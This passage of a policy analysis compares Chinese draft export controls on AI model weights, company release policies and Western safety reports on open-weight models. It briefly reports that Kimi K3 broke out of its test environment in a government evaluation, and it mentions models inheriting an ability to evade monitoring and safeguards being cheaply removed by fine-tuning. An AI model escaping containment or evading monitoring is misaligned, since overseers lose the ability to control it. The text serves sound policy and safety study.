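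The restricted entries include the "core technology" of large models. That means the weights, important checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, architecture designs, and methods that make training or running a model more efficient. A model can qualify in any of these ways:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ calculations to train it.
- It has at least two trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading" level, which the draft defines as a place in the world's top ten.

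Meeting any one of these thresholds is enough. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and ChinaTalk (2026), which published a close reading of the draft, both interpret them this way. A Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), instead describes the restricted models as ones trained on "important data" that also have two trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. Important data is a Chinese legal category for information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety.

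Jincheng Tongda & Neal's reading is more convincing because it treats the training-data rules as separate entries. One would restrict models trained on important data, and another would ban the export of models trained on core data, a more sensitive category. A model could be exempt from the first entry if, for instance, important data made up no more than 0.1% of its training data and it met further conditions. The law firm warns that an exempt model would still be subject to the size, computing and ranking tests.

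Having alternatives makes a large practical difference in China, where developers are short of chips. Many of them use a design called mixture of experts, in which a model uses only a small part of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word). By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per active parameter per token. One of Alibaba's models is called Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which indicates 2.4 trillion parameters in total and 95 billion active ones. If Alibaba trained it on 40 trillion tokens, a figure assumed here for illustration, the total would be:

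6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (40 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.3 × 10²⁵

That is less than a quarter of the computing threshold, though the model easily passes the parameter threshold. Alibaba would need to train it on about 175 trillion tokens to reach the computing threshold. ChinaTalk cites estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that no Chinese model released by 20 October had reached 10²⁶ calculations and that the largest had used about a fifth as many. Four Chinese models had passed two trillion parameters. If the draft applied only to models that passed both thresholds, it would restrict no existing Chinese model.

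The ranking test is the vaguest. The draft refers to public evaluations by "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, in China or abroad, but names none. A model can qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, the number of requests it receives worldwide, safety, training efficiency or other measures. ChinaTalk notes that ranking bodies often disagree and that a place on a narrow top-ten list might be enough to qualify.

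A model that meets a threshold can still reach foreign users by several routes. The commerce ministry's answers to reporters, published with the draft, explain how it would treat most of these routes. Jincheng Tongda & Neal apply the answers to typical business arrangements.

| How a restricted model reaches users abroad | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| API, app, website or online software service | No export licence needed |
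| Lightweight version on the user's own device | No export licence needed |
| Company's own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Copy of the weights for a foreign customer | Licence |
| Open publication of the weights | Automatic licence |

Exempting hosted access makes sense whether the aim is safety or commercial advantage, because the provider keeps the weights. The treatment of open publication is more surprising, because a company could expect automatic approval to release its weights to everyone but would need a licence, which could be refused, to give them to one foreign bank.

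This arrangement is backwards for someone worried about misuse, because a bank is easier to supervise than the whole internet. It also differs from Chen's scheme, which would require a security assessment before a frontier model's release. The ministry presented the arrangement as support for open-source innovation and said its easier procedures reflected "graded and classified" management, so officials have adopted the scholars' terms and part of their design.

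The ministry offered automatic licensing for restricted technologies, saying that it would "basically" allow exports as soon as companies reported them, which leaves some room for exceptions. The draft would ban the export of other technologies outright. These include AI technology for conducting cyberattacks and for generating and altering malicious code, when aimed at sensitive systems such as critical infrastructure, defence or core government networks. Technology for AI-assisted vulnerability discovery would be restricted rather than banned, because defenders use it too. Huang would go further and bar developers from publishing models that could be used to find vulnerabilities.

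### What was in force by November

The licensing rules were still a proposal in mid-November 2026. The ministries took comments until 15 November, and Ding and Anderson called the rules a draft that month. The registration requirement, however, took effect on the day the draft was published. Until the final catalogue comes into force, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, including those already under way.

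According to etnet's *《中國要聞》商務部、科技部：擬禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物醫藥、光伏三個領域40項技術* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on the announcement, a company must register when it transfers ownership of a technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases by notice. The company must give details of itself and the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value.

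The registration form has a field for the recipient, which does not suit a model that anyone can download. It also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release and to code shared within a corporate group. Companies have to judge for themselves whether they need to register. ChinaTalk found no earlier catalogue revision that came with interim registration, and believes officials want better data before they decide what to license.

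Registration did not stop releases in the first week. On 22 October, the CCTV commentary account Yuyuan Tantian reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. The news site IT之家 (IT Home) carried the claim in *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* ("DeepSeek and MiniMax complete registration, open release and overseas licensing"). The process took the two companies six days at most. Their cases may not be typical, since both companies are prominent and a state media account had good reason to show the new system working smoothly.

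The draft is milder than the summer talks suggested. Officials had discussed limiting closed models as well as open ones, but the draft does not restrict hosted access to either. It also does not restrict weights that are already public, which is consistent with the sources' hint that new limits might apply only to future models.

### What companies decide for themselves

Companies began to grade their own releases before the government had finished its rules. Z.AI staged its release of GLM-5.3. Ding and Anderson report that it carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it published the weights in August 2026. Such a delay helps most if the model can find flaws, because defenders can fix some of those flaws before attackers can download the model. It doesn't protect organisations that Z.AI never contacted or that ignored the warning,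 and the head start ends when the weights are published.

Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship Qwen model private in November. In December it published a much smaller model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, according to a headline from the news site TechNode. Releasing small models openly while keeping the strongest behind an API is consistent with graded release, but also with simply selling access to the best product. Without published criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether Alibaba withheld the flagship for safety or commercial reasons.

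Developers can also make the model itself less dangerous, as Tencent did with Hy4 and Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing material on cyberattacks from training offers a good balance of cost and effectiveness, though no method can eliminate the risk. If models were graded by capability tests, developers could use this approach to move a model into a lower tier. Rules based on size or overall ranking don't give them this incentive, because a two-trillion-parameter model would be restricted even if it couldn't carry out cyberattacks.

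In December 2026, DeepSeek published the most detailed conditions. It assigns a model to one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models. IT之家's *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* ("DeepSeek publishes a risk-control document for open-source AI") sets out what each level requires.

| Level | Trigger | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | None beyond the classification |
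| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards, explicit approval and a test without guardrails; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | Red-line analysis that documents a sufficient margin of safety |

DeepSeek makes the comparison separately for each of its four risk areas, so a model could be L1 for manipulation and L2 for cyberattacks. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), an overall benchmark ranking does not determine the level. This is closer to Huang's approach than to the ministry's, because skill at writing poetry or designing websites does not by itself make a model harder to publish.

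The requirement to test without guardrails is also well suited to open weights, because people who download a model can run it without them.

The comparison with other open models is a weakness because it lets the least careful company raise the limit for everyone who follows the rule. Suppose another company carelessly publishes a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks. Any DeepSeek model that is slightly weaker at them would then fall into L1, and DeepSeek could publish it without a red-line analysis. DeepSeek could rightly reply that this release alone would add little, because attackers already had something better.

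DeepSeek also applies the conditions to itself. It bases its red lines mainly on expert judgement and, according to Actualno, records the margin of safety internally. The policy could still restrain DeepSeek, particularly if staff take it seriously, but outsiders cannot check a decision unless the company publishes its analysis. DeepSeek can also change the policy when releasing weights becomes more profitable.

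### Kimi K3 under each scheme

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much the choice of trigger for withholding weights matters. Moonshot announced the 2.8-trillion-parameter model on 16 July 2026 and uploaded the full weights on 27 July. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) reports that within a day K3 had overtaken Anthropic's Fable 5 on a widely watched leaderboard for frontend coding (programming the parts of a website or app that users see). K3 also broke out of its testing environment in a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, although Ding and Anderson add that it did not try to break into other companies' websites.

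| Scheme | What counts | Likely treatment of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chen's three tiers | Importance to the state | Security assessment and export control |
| Huang's negative list | Help with weapons or finding vulnerabilities | Depends on tests of those abilities |
| October draft, if K3 were unpublished | Size, computing or ranking | Restricted, with an automatic licence for open release |
| October draft, as things stand | Whether the weights are already public | Published weights exempt |
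| DeepSeek's policy | Comparison with other models in each risk area | Probably L2 for cyberattacks |

Under Chen's scheme, K3 is clearly too advanced for the basic tier and would probably count as frontier technology, so Moonshot would have to pass an assessment before publishing it. Officials could move it to the top tier by deciding that it was core technology bearing on national security, and Moonshot could not tell from the scheme in advance how they would decide.

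If Huang's rule covers any model that can find any vulnerability, K3 almost certainly belongs on his list, along with many weaker coding models. If it covers only models that give an attacker substantial new help, someone would have to measure that help first. K3's parameter count and coding leaderboard rank don't matter for the list. Its escape from the test environment is a reason to examine its hacking ability closely, but doesn't show how well it finds flaws in other people's systems.

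K3 is much quicker to classify under the October draft. Epoch AI's estimates put it below the computing threshold, but it has 40% more parameters than the draft allows, which is enough for it to qualify. Its position on the frontend leaderboard might also have qualified it as a leading model in July. If Moonshot wanted to publish K3 under the final rules, it could apply for an automatic licence, but the weights have been public since July, so the draft does not cover them. It could still cover material that Moonshot has kept private, such as training code or an unpublished checkpoint.

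K3's level under DeepSeek's policy is the least certain. Its general strength suggests that it was at least close to the best open-weight model for cyberattacks in July, which would make it L2. Moonshot would then have had to test it without guardrails and compare the results with fixed red lines. A lead in frontend coding does not show whether K3 matched the best American models at cyberattacks. If it did, it would be L3, and its weights would stay private unless Moonshot could document a margin of safety.

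What actually happened was more permissive than any of these schemes except perhaps the October draft, since nobody stopped Moonshot from publishing.

### Are the lines in the right place?

Fixed thresholds go out of date quickly. The figure of 10²⁶ calculations comes from an American executive order of 2023, and three years later no released Chinese model was estimated to have reached it. The parameter threshold covers four models today but could soon cover nearly every Chinese flagship. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from several developers, including DeepSeek and Z.AI, to pass two trillion parameters, and Alibaba announced in September that it planned models of five to ten trillion. Better training methods could also let a small model do something dangerous without reaching either threshold.

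ChinaTalk notes that a parameter threshold also gives developers an incentive to stop just below it, at 1.9 trillion parameters for example, or to rush out a larger model before the final rules arrive, since weights that are already public are exempt. The second incentive is a problem for a safety rule because it rewards developers for publishing a model before anyone has examined it closely.

The ministry has replied that it will adjust the catalogue as technology develops. The top-ten test and DeepSeek's comparisons also update automatically. By November 2026, Chinese models had slipped in at least one prominent ranking. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 47 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, 65. A rule based on overall ranking would therefore become looser for Chinese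 models without anyone amending it.

But a model that drops to eleventh place is just as able to help with a biological weapon as it was the week before. If the ten models above it are closed, publishing it could still give attackers something they did not have. A moving ranking shows which models are ahead, so it is a better guide to commercial value than to danger. Numerical thresholds are more useful for deciding which models to test than which to publish. A regulator could require every model above a certain size to take the same tests for cyber and biological abilities, and use the results to decide whether it can be published. The size threshold would still need updating, but mistakes in setting it would do less harm.

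A more basic objection is that export control protects China's advantage more than anyone's safety. Much of the draft supports this. The controls apply when technology leaves China, so they don't address a criminal in China who obtains the same weights. A model can qualify for control by ranking in the top ten for training efficiency, which has little to do with danger, or for safety, so a developer could face controls because its model was unusually safe. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue when they are no longer advanced, but doesn't mention removing those that prove safe. ChinaTalk places the frontier-model controls among those that seem mainly to protect intellectual property, and the controls on training data and cyber capabilities among those that protect state security.

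The ministry gives safety as one of its reasons, and its answers mention attacks on critical infrastructure, technology falling into the hands of "non-state actors", and keeping AI under human control. The proposed bans on malicious-code technology fit that explanation well. Chinese leaders may not see a conflict between the two aims, since Xi told a study session in 2020 that protecting intellectual property bears on national security.

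Officials probably license open publication automatically to keep the benefits of openness for now while they collect information and build a system they could tighten later. If they mainly wanted to protect China's advantage, they would have little reason to allow the release of its best weights, and if they mainly feared misuse, they would test those weights first. Charles Li, an analyst at the security research organisation TeamT5, told Ding and Anderson that China was trying to balance "international commercialization and strategic control". The state planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up new safety standards for AI developers, which could supply the missing tests.

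Review could also slow down developers, especially small ones. Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute warned that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese AI companies and global cloud providers, and he found it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). The ministry says it consulted the main companies before publishing the draft. Smaller companies could comment during the public consultation, after the ministry had proposed its thresholds.

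Size thresholds are a fairly good answer to this objection, because a small laboratory cannot usually afford to train a two-trillion-parameter model. The top-ten test is riskier for small developers, because a start-up with an excellent specialised model might qualify without realising it, and would have to decide for itself whether to register. The ministry also does not say in its answers whether a university that adapts Kimi K3 and publishes the result would need a licence. The original weights are already public, but the new ones are not until the university uploads them.

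Chen's scheme requires only a filing at the lowest tier, though even that is a burden for a developer who publishes a new version every week. DeepSeek's L1 is even lighter for a company that can classify its own model, but a small team might lack the staff to test four risk areas properly. A regulator could reduce the burden by publishing standard tests, paying for small developers to use them, and setting a deadline after which an unanswered application counts as approved. It could also offer developers who pass some protection from liability, which would give small companies a reason to take part in the review instead of trying to stay below the threshold.

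## How Western safety reports weigh the same question

European researchers have also proposed graded release, and American officials concluded in 2024 that they lacked the evidence to restrict open weights. The fullest review of that evidence is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio's expert group published in February 2026. It grew out of a request by governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and it leaves policy choices to them.

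### A scientific report that leaves policy to governments

The report is international, but Western institutions led the work. More than 30 countries and organisations, including China, India, Kenya and Brazil, nominated experts to a panel that gave technical feedback. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, both of Tsinghua University, were senior advisers, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was in the writing group. But Bengio works in Montreal, his institute Mila and the British government's AI Security Institute ran the secretariat, and most of the writers are based in Europe or North America. The United States is not listed among the panel's countries. Bengio had final responsibility for the text, and the panel did not endorse any policy, so China's participation does not show that Beijing agrees with it.

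The safety report lists many of the same benefits as Chinese supporters of open models, chiefly access for poorer regions and the freedom to adapt a model to local needs. According to the report, these benefits may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, but even this depends on how much risk decision-makers are willing to accept.

Western safety reports warn that attackers can remove an open model's safeguards and can also study the model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. One company's open release may therefore expose another company that keeps its weights private.

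The report treats the irreversibility of releasing a model openly as partly a matter of degree. Nobody can recall every copy, but sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take the model down. This is a significant barrier for many casual wrongdoers, who may not know where else to look, though a determined one can still find a saved copy.

The report makes only a narrow connection between open weights and loss of control. Developers who build on an open model inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to evade monitoring. Such a flaw could spread and persist through open release, but the report doesn't claim that release causes it. Concordia AI and Z.AI take a fairly similar view in their framework.

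The evidence is strongest that safeguards can be removed from open-weight models. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to frontier AI, cites an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025 update) says that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to perform harmful tasks or disable safeguards, and it calls the methods for reducing these risks immature. The number of altered models does not show how much harm they did, because some may have few users or help a criminal no more than a search engine would.

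There is some evidence that developers can make open models safer. In one experiment, removing harmful examples from the training data was ten times more effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning than defences added after training. OpenAI also fine-tuned its open gpt-oss models for harm and reported that they did not reach its thresholds for high capability, though it was testing its own product. The safety report concludes that a key unknown is how well any of these defences work outside the laboratory.

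Bengio's team says it makes no specific policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for proof. In an interview for Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, he said that AI was advancing much faster than the means of managing its risks, which "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers". Bengio also co-chairs a United Nations scientific panel on AI, which presented its first report in July 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the panel's co-chairs also declined to recommend policies, because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

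Even so, the one firm piece of advice in the section on open weights is that developers should not release open-weight models without evaluating the risks, to avoid catastrophic harm. It also says they should test an open model more than a closed one because other people can fine-tune it. This is advice and not a proposed law, but following it would require more evaluation than leading Chinese companies have shown they do for most of their models.

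The *International AI Safety Report* has become more cautious about using marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what already exists, to evaluate openness. The first report (2025) described a high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be evaluated this way. A year later, the report called it "one approach" and warned that marginal risk was complex to estimate and that small increases could add up.

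### European tiers and American monitoring

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, goes further by proposing a policy. In *Beyond the Binary*, written in July 2025 but usually cited in its February 2026 version, Bengüsu Özcan, Alex Petropoulos and Max Reddel argue that a developer should open a model only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be managed. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas a government following the marginal-risk approach could allow a model's release simply because similar models are already available.

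In rough outline, their tiered system would keep most models open to everyone. If a frontier model passed a defined danger threshold but was clearly useful to science, the developer could let approved researchers download it, much as UK Biobank gives approved researchers access to health data. Other researchers could use a "sandbox", an isolated environment for running experiments on the model without receiving its weights. A virologist might get a copy after a check on her identity and her laboratory's security, while a student could only send the model questions and study its behaviour.

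Özcan and her co-authors leave the thresholds to government AI safety institutes, working with specialists in fields such as chemical weapons. They suggest that the institutes borrow the "safety case" from the UK AI Security Institute, in which a developer makes a precise claim and supports it with evidence and argument. The claim might be that a fine-tuned version of the model cannot guide a novice through making a pathogen. This approach is more concrete than the Chinese proposals to withhold "core" technology, but like them it lacks a number or test that a company could apply today.

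Verified access would do little for a government worried about its foreign supplier, because whoever approves researchers can also refuse them, and a sandbox can be closed just as an API can. Özcan and her co-authors accept this limitation. They ask whether some future models will be too dangerous for any tier of openness, "leaving most of the world without access to them", and answer that this may be the safest course, especially if governments and experts agree on it. A Chinese author who sees dependence on foreign models as a danger in itself would want to know which governments would have a say in that decision.

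Özcan and her co-authors base their case for common standards partly on a comparison between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic had warned that Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and kept its weights private. DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that companies follow different rules, but it does not show that R1 was as dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure whether a model can help with such weapons, as Özcan and her co-authors partly concede.

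A year earlier, in July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, had examined the same problem in a report on powerful models with widely available weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* summarises the report as concluding that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions, but that the government should build the capacity to monitor the models and to act as they improved. The NTIA wrote this before R1, when the strongest open models were further behind the closed ones, so its conclusion is more useful as history than as a judgement on models like Kimi K3. China's draft export rules of October 2026 probably reflect similar reasoning.

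### The Western and Chinese texts compared

The table compares these reports with the main Chinese texts on six questions. The texts within each column do not all agree, and they are of different kinds. A scientific review is bound to sound more careful than a policy essay, whichever country it comes from.

| Question | International and European reports | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| What is release compared with? | *International AI Safety Report 2026*: existing models and other technologies. *Beyond the Binary*: a required standard of safety | Jia and colleagues: a race between rivals. DeepSeek: other companies' models |
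| Who benefits? | Researchers, small developers and poorer regions | The same groups, plus Chinese industry and the Global South as a bloc |
| Is being cut off by a foreign supplier a safety risk? | Not among the international report's eight risk areas | Yes, in the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 |
| How is loss of control tied to openness? | Inherited flaws spread and are hard to fix | Tse and colleagues: no substantial evidence that openness makes it worse. DeepSeek: a possible reason to withhold weights |
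| What evidence is offered? | Experiments on safeguards, benchmark comparisons and company cases | Jia and colleagues: a user survey and download figures. Tse and colleagues: experiments on safeguards |
| What is recommended? | *International AI Safety Report 2026*: testing before release, but no specific policy. *Beyond the Binary*: tiers | Jia and colleagues: more cooperation. Chen: security assessments. Huang: a list of models to withhold |

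Framework 3.0 and the international report differ most on whether losing access to a foreign supplier is a safety risk. The international report's eight risk areas include cyberattacks, biological weapons, labour markets and human autonomy, but not the loss of a foreign supplier. If a hospital system in Nairobi stopped working because Washington had barred foreigners from an American model, a Chinese official could cite Framework 3.0 to classify this as a failure of AI safety. Bengio's team would more likely see it as a problem of access.

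This difference affects how each side judges a closed model. If being cut off is a safety risk, keeping a model closed puts foreign users at risk, and a regulator has to weigh that against the danger of misuse. If being cut off is only an economic loss, almost all the safety arguments are against publishing the model. The Chinese definition has a practical advantage, because a hospital's patients are harmed whether its system fails through a software fault or a foreign government's decision. But it also lets a government present its industrial policy as safety policy, so whether a cutoff counts as a safety risk should depend on what would stop working and whether users have an alternative.

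The gap on this question is narrower than the table suggests. In a foreword to the international report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes that AI safety for India and the Global South is closely tied to inclusion, and that "responsible openness" of models is also essential. *Beyond the Binary* notes that the French company Mistral presents open weights as a way for France to gain sovereignty in AI. The sovereignty argument is therefore not unique to China, although Chinese writers have taken it further.

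Western and Chinese authors often measure different things. Download figures and user surveys show that people want open models and find them useful, while fine-tuning experiments show that safeguards can be removed. Both findings can be true of the same model. Neither kind of evidence shows how many people would suffer if a regulator withheld a particular model, or how many crimes that would prevent.

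Bengio and the Shanghai Jiao Tong group both want rivals to cooperate, but in different ways. Jia and colleagues hope each company will publish because it would like the others to publish. Bengio told Transformer that countries have a rational interest in an international agreement because "you want the other guy to follow some rules", as with nuclear weapons. His version relies on self-interest and mutual restraint rather than the change of heart that Jia and colleagues ask for. However, each side would need a way to check that the other is keeping its word, which is difficult once a model's weights are public and anyone can run them in private.

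### A cautious West and an open China?

The American government promotes open models, although the best-known texts give the impression that the West is cautious about them and China favours them. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House called for "leading open models founded on American values". The blogger bturtel notes in *Flooding the AI Frontier* that OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models soon afterwards and admitted that Chinese competition was part of the reason. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, European proponents of tiers, write in the opinion article *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that governments "from Brussels to Beijing" are promoting more open AI, and that Washington sees geostrategic value in advanced open-weight models.

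American rules are also light. Tanner and colleagues describe a June 2026 executive order under which developers of the most advanced models may choose to give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The order expressly rules out any mandatory licence. China's October draft would require a licence to publish the weights of a world-leading model, even if officials granted it automatically. If the draft takes effect unchanged, a Chinese company publishing such a model will have more formal duties than an American company.

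The European Union is stricter than Washington. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. But in 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk uses by 16 months. These obligations cover uses such as hiring or medical devices, so the delay is weak evidence of European views on open weights.

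Kimi K3 intensified the American disagreement in July 2026. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, described a "big debate" in Washington and Silicon Valley over open models, a field dominated by Chinese companies. The question was whether the United States should treat these models as a threat, compete with open models of its own, or rely on closed ones. According to the Sinica Podcast, a programme on Chinese affairs, the technology investor David Sacks attacked what he saw as a "closed lab duopoly". The same episode discussed a report that about 80% of the companies backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz run on Chinese open models. That figure is second-hand and may be unreliable, but a ban on Chinese models would affect some American start-ups.

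The companies divide roughly by what they sell. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Free models threaten Anthropic's revenue, while Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model and Hugging Face distributes open models. These interests are worth allowing for, as is Alibaba's part in the Shanghai Jiao Tong report, but they don't prove that any of the companies is wrong about safety.

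Meta's record also shows that an American developer can be as relaxed about releasing models as a Chinese one. According to *Beyond the Binary*, Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework. Meta's licence forbade military use, but Llama models were allegedly used in Chinese military projects.

The contrast is also weak on the Chinese side, since Huang Li, Chen Bing and DeepSeek all favour some limits on publication. In 2025 Özcan and her co-authors wondered whether Beijing might restrain its companies' open releases. They also thought Washington might encourage open models up to a certain level of capability and protect the strongest as national security assets. By October 2026 Beijing, rather than Washington, had drafted controls on its strongest models, though they were mild.

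Some Chinese scholars reverse the contrast. In July 2026, Yao Xu and colleagues argued in *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, that Western countries had gradually played down AI safety while China was advancing development and security together. As evidence, they cite the change in American policy under President Trump, the Paris and India summits, and the renaming of the British and American AI safety institutes. They present China's open models as an international public good for countries that have had to depend on others' technology and accept others' rules.

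Yao Xu and colleagues are right about the direction of American policy, but some of their other evidence is weak. India, which hosted the second summit, is not a Western country. The British institute replaced "safety" with "security" in its name, but it helped run the international report and later tested Kimi K3. The Fudan team also writes that safety has lost some emphasis in AI policy worldwide, which would make the change less specific to the West.

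A better distinction may be between governments and everyone else. Before its July 2026 dialogue on AI in Geneva, the United Nations received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to put capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI) first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, and the summary does not separate Western governments from the rest. Still, the result fits the pattern in both China and the United States, where officials tend to stress growth and access and many scientists stress the dangers.

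### Chinese readers and co-authors

Chinese institutions have mostly treated the international report as a serious scientific source rather than a Western attack on open models. Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published a commentary, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report*, on 24 February 2026, three weeks after the report came out. In it, Liu and Yuan (2026) describe the report as the work of more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and organisations, and ask whether the world has become safer since the previous edition. They discuss balancing risks and opportunities in general, so the commentary is weak evidence of their views on open weights. Yuan Luming also worked on the July report that accused Western countries of neglecting safety, but a scholar can respect Bengio's scientific work and still criticise Western governments for moving away from it.

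China Daily used the report to show China's progress. It picked out the finding that open-weight models such as DeepSeek's and Alibaba's had narrowed the gap with the best closed models, in some cases to less than a year. It also said the report highlighted China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies. Bengio's team also sees the narrowing gap as a reason for concern, because a dangerous ability that first appears in a closed model may reach a downloadable one within months.

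*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) is better evidence of agreement, because Chinese experts helped to write it. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff from Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. The steering committee included Xue Lan, Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Brian Tse of Concordia AI, and Zhou Bowen, the head of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

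Bengio and colleagues write that publishing the weights of some models might enable serious misuse, even with safeguards, while keeping others closed might hold back science or concentrate power. A third group, they write, might be dangerous either way. They also credit open models with reducing "single points of failure", which comes close to the Chinese worry that a supplier can switch off a service.

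They call the management of open-weight risks an "area of mutual interest", because the models cross borders and no single developer can control them. The term comes from the first edition, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which compares such research to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus share although they compete for customers. Similarly, an American laboratory could show a Chinese one how to stop a model from relearning how to make a pathogen. Sharing the method would have little commercial cost and would make people in both countries safer. Jia Kai and Zhao Jing had earlier used the same reasoning to treat AI safety as a global public good.

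According to the research agenda, such methods are still limited. "Unlearning" means altering a trained model so that it loses a dangerous ability. The best tamper-resistant versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Filtering the training data works better, but researchers do not yet know which kinds of ability it works for. The strongest result cited concerns biological hazards, so it does not establish that Moonshot's removal of hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro will work as well. Bengio and colleagues also want developers to test how harmful a model could become after malicious retraining, and report that few do.

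The Chinese contributors agreed to research priorities, which is a much smaller commitment than agreeing to restrict releases. The document is not a policy text, and its contributors did not all agree on how to rank the priorities. Its agreement with the other reports is also less independent than it looks, because two of its lead writers each worked on another of the main texts on the subject. Stephen Casper was in the writing group for the international report, and Oskar Galeev of Concordia AI helped write the open-weight framework with Z.AI.

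These specialists also met in Shanghai during the July 2026 World AI Conference. *AI Safety in China* (2026), Concordia AI's newsletter, lists Bengio, Xue, Zhou, the American sociologist Alondra Nelson and the United Nations technology envoy Amandeep Singh Gill as speakers at the organisation's forum on frontier and agentic AI safety. Nelson, like Yao and Zhang, had been a senior adviser to the international report. The newsletter's summary of the forum includes open weights among the main topics, alongside recursive self-improvement and global governance. Xi gave his speech in the same city that month, so open weights were on the agenda of both China's leadership and Chinese and Western safety experts. Speaking at the same forum is only modest evidence of agreement, particularly as most of these speakers already knew one another's work.

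## Does publishing weights add much danger?

Researchers have tested what open models can do, how often they refuse requests and how far they trail closed models, while security companies have reported which models attackers use. This evidence is indirect, because measuring the marginal risk of a release directly would require comparing the world after it with the same world without it. Most of the evidence concerns cyberattacks, with much less on biological weapons and very little on loss of control.

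### Open and closed models on a Chinese monitor

Concordia AI runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which tests models from different developers on the same benchmarks. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. It gave models capability scores, safety scores and a risk index in four areas. Over the previous year, the highest risk index had risen by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biology, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemistry.

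The most capable models were mostly closed. Across the wider field, open and closed models had similar capability and safety scores, except in biology, where open models scored notably lower. A supporter of open models could fairly conclude that the developer matters more than whether the weights are published. The GPT and Claude families had consistently low risk indices, but Grok, whose leading versions are also closed, showed a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk.

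The comparison makes open models look safer than they are, however, because a safety score describes a model as its developer released it. People who download the weights can remove the refusals, so the score is a poor guide to what a determined attacker could get from the model. But many models rarely refused to begin with. In one biology test, only 15% of all the models refused more than 80% of harmful questions, and 35% refused fewer than 20%.

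On 19 July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform, and in August it announced that risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. Its first-quarter report had found better misuse safeguards, and both findings can be right if capabilities grew faster than safeguards improved. New tests can also change an index, so part of the rise may come from the new version. The index rates each model separately and does not measure how much danger publishing its weights adds.

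### GLM-5.2 and the missing refusals

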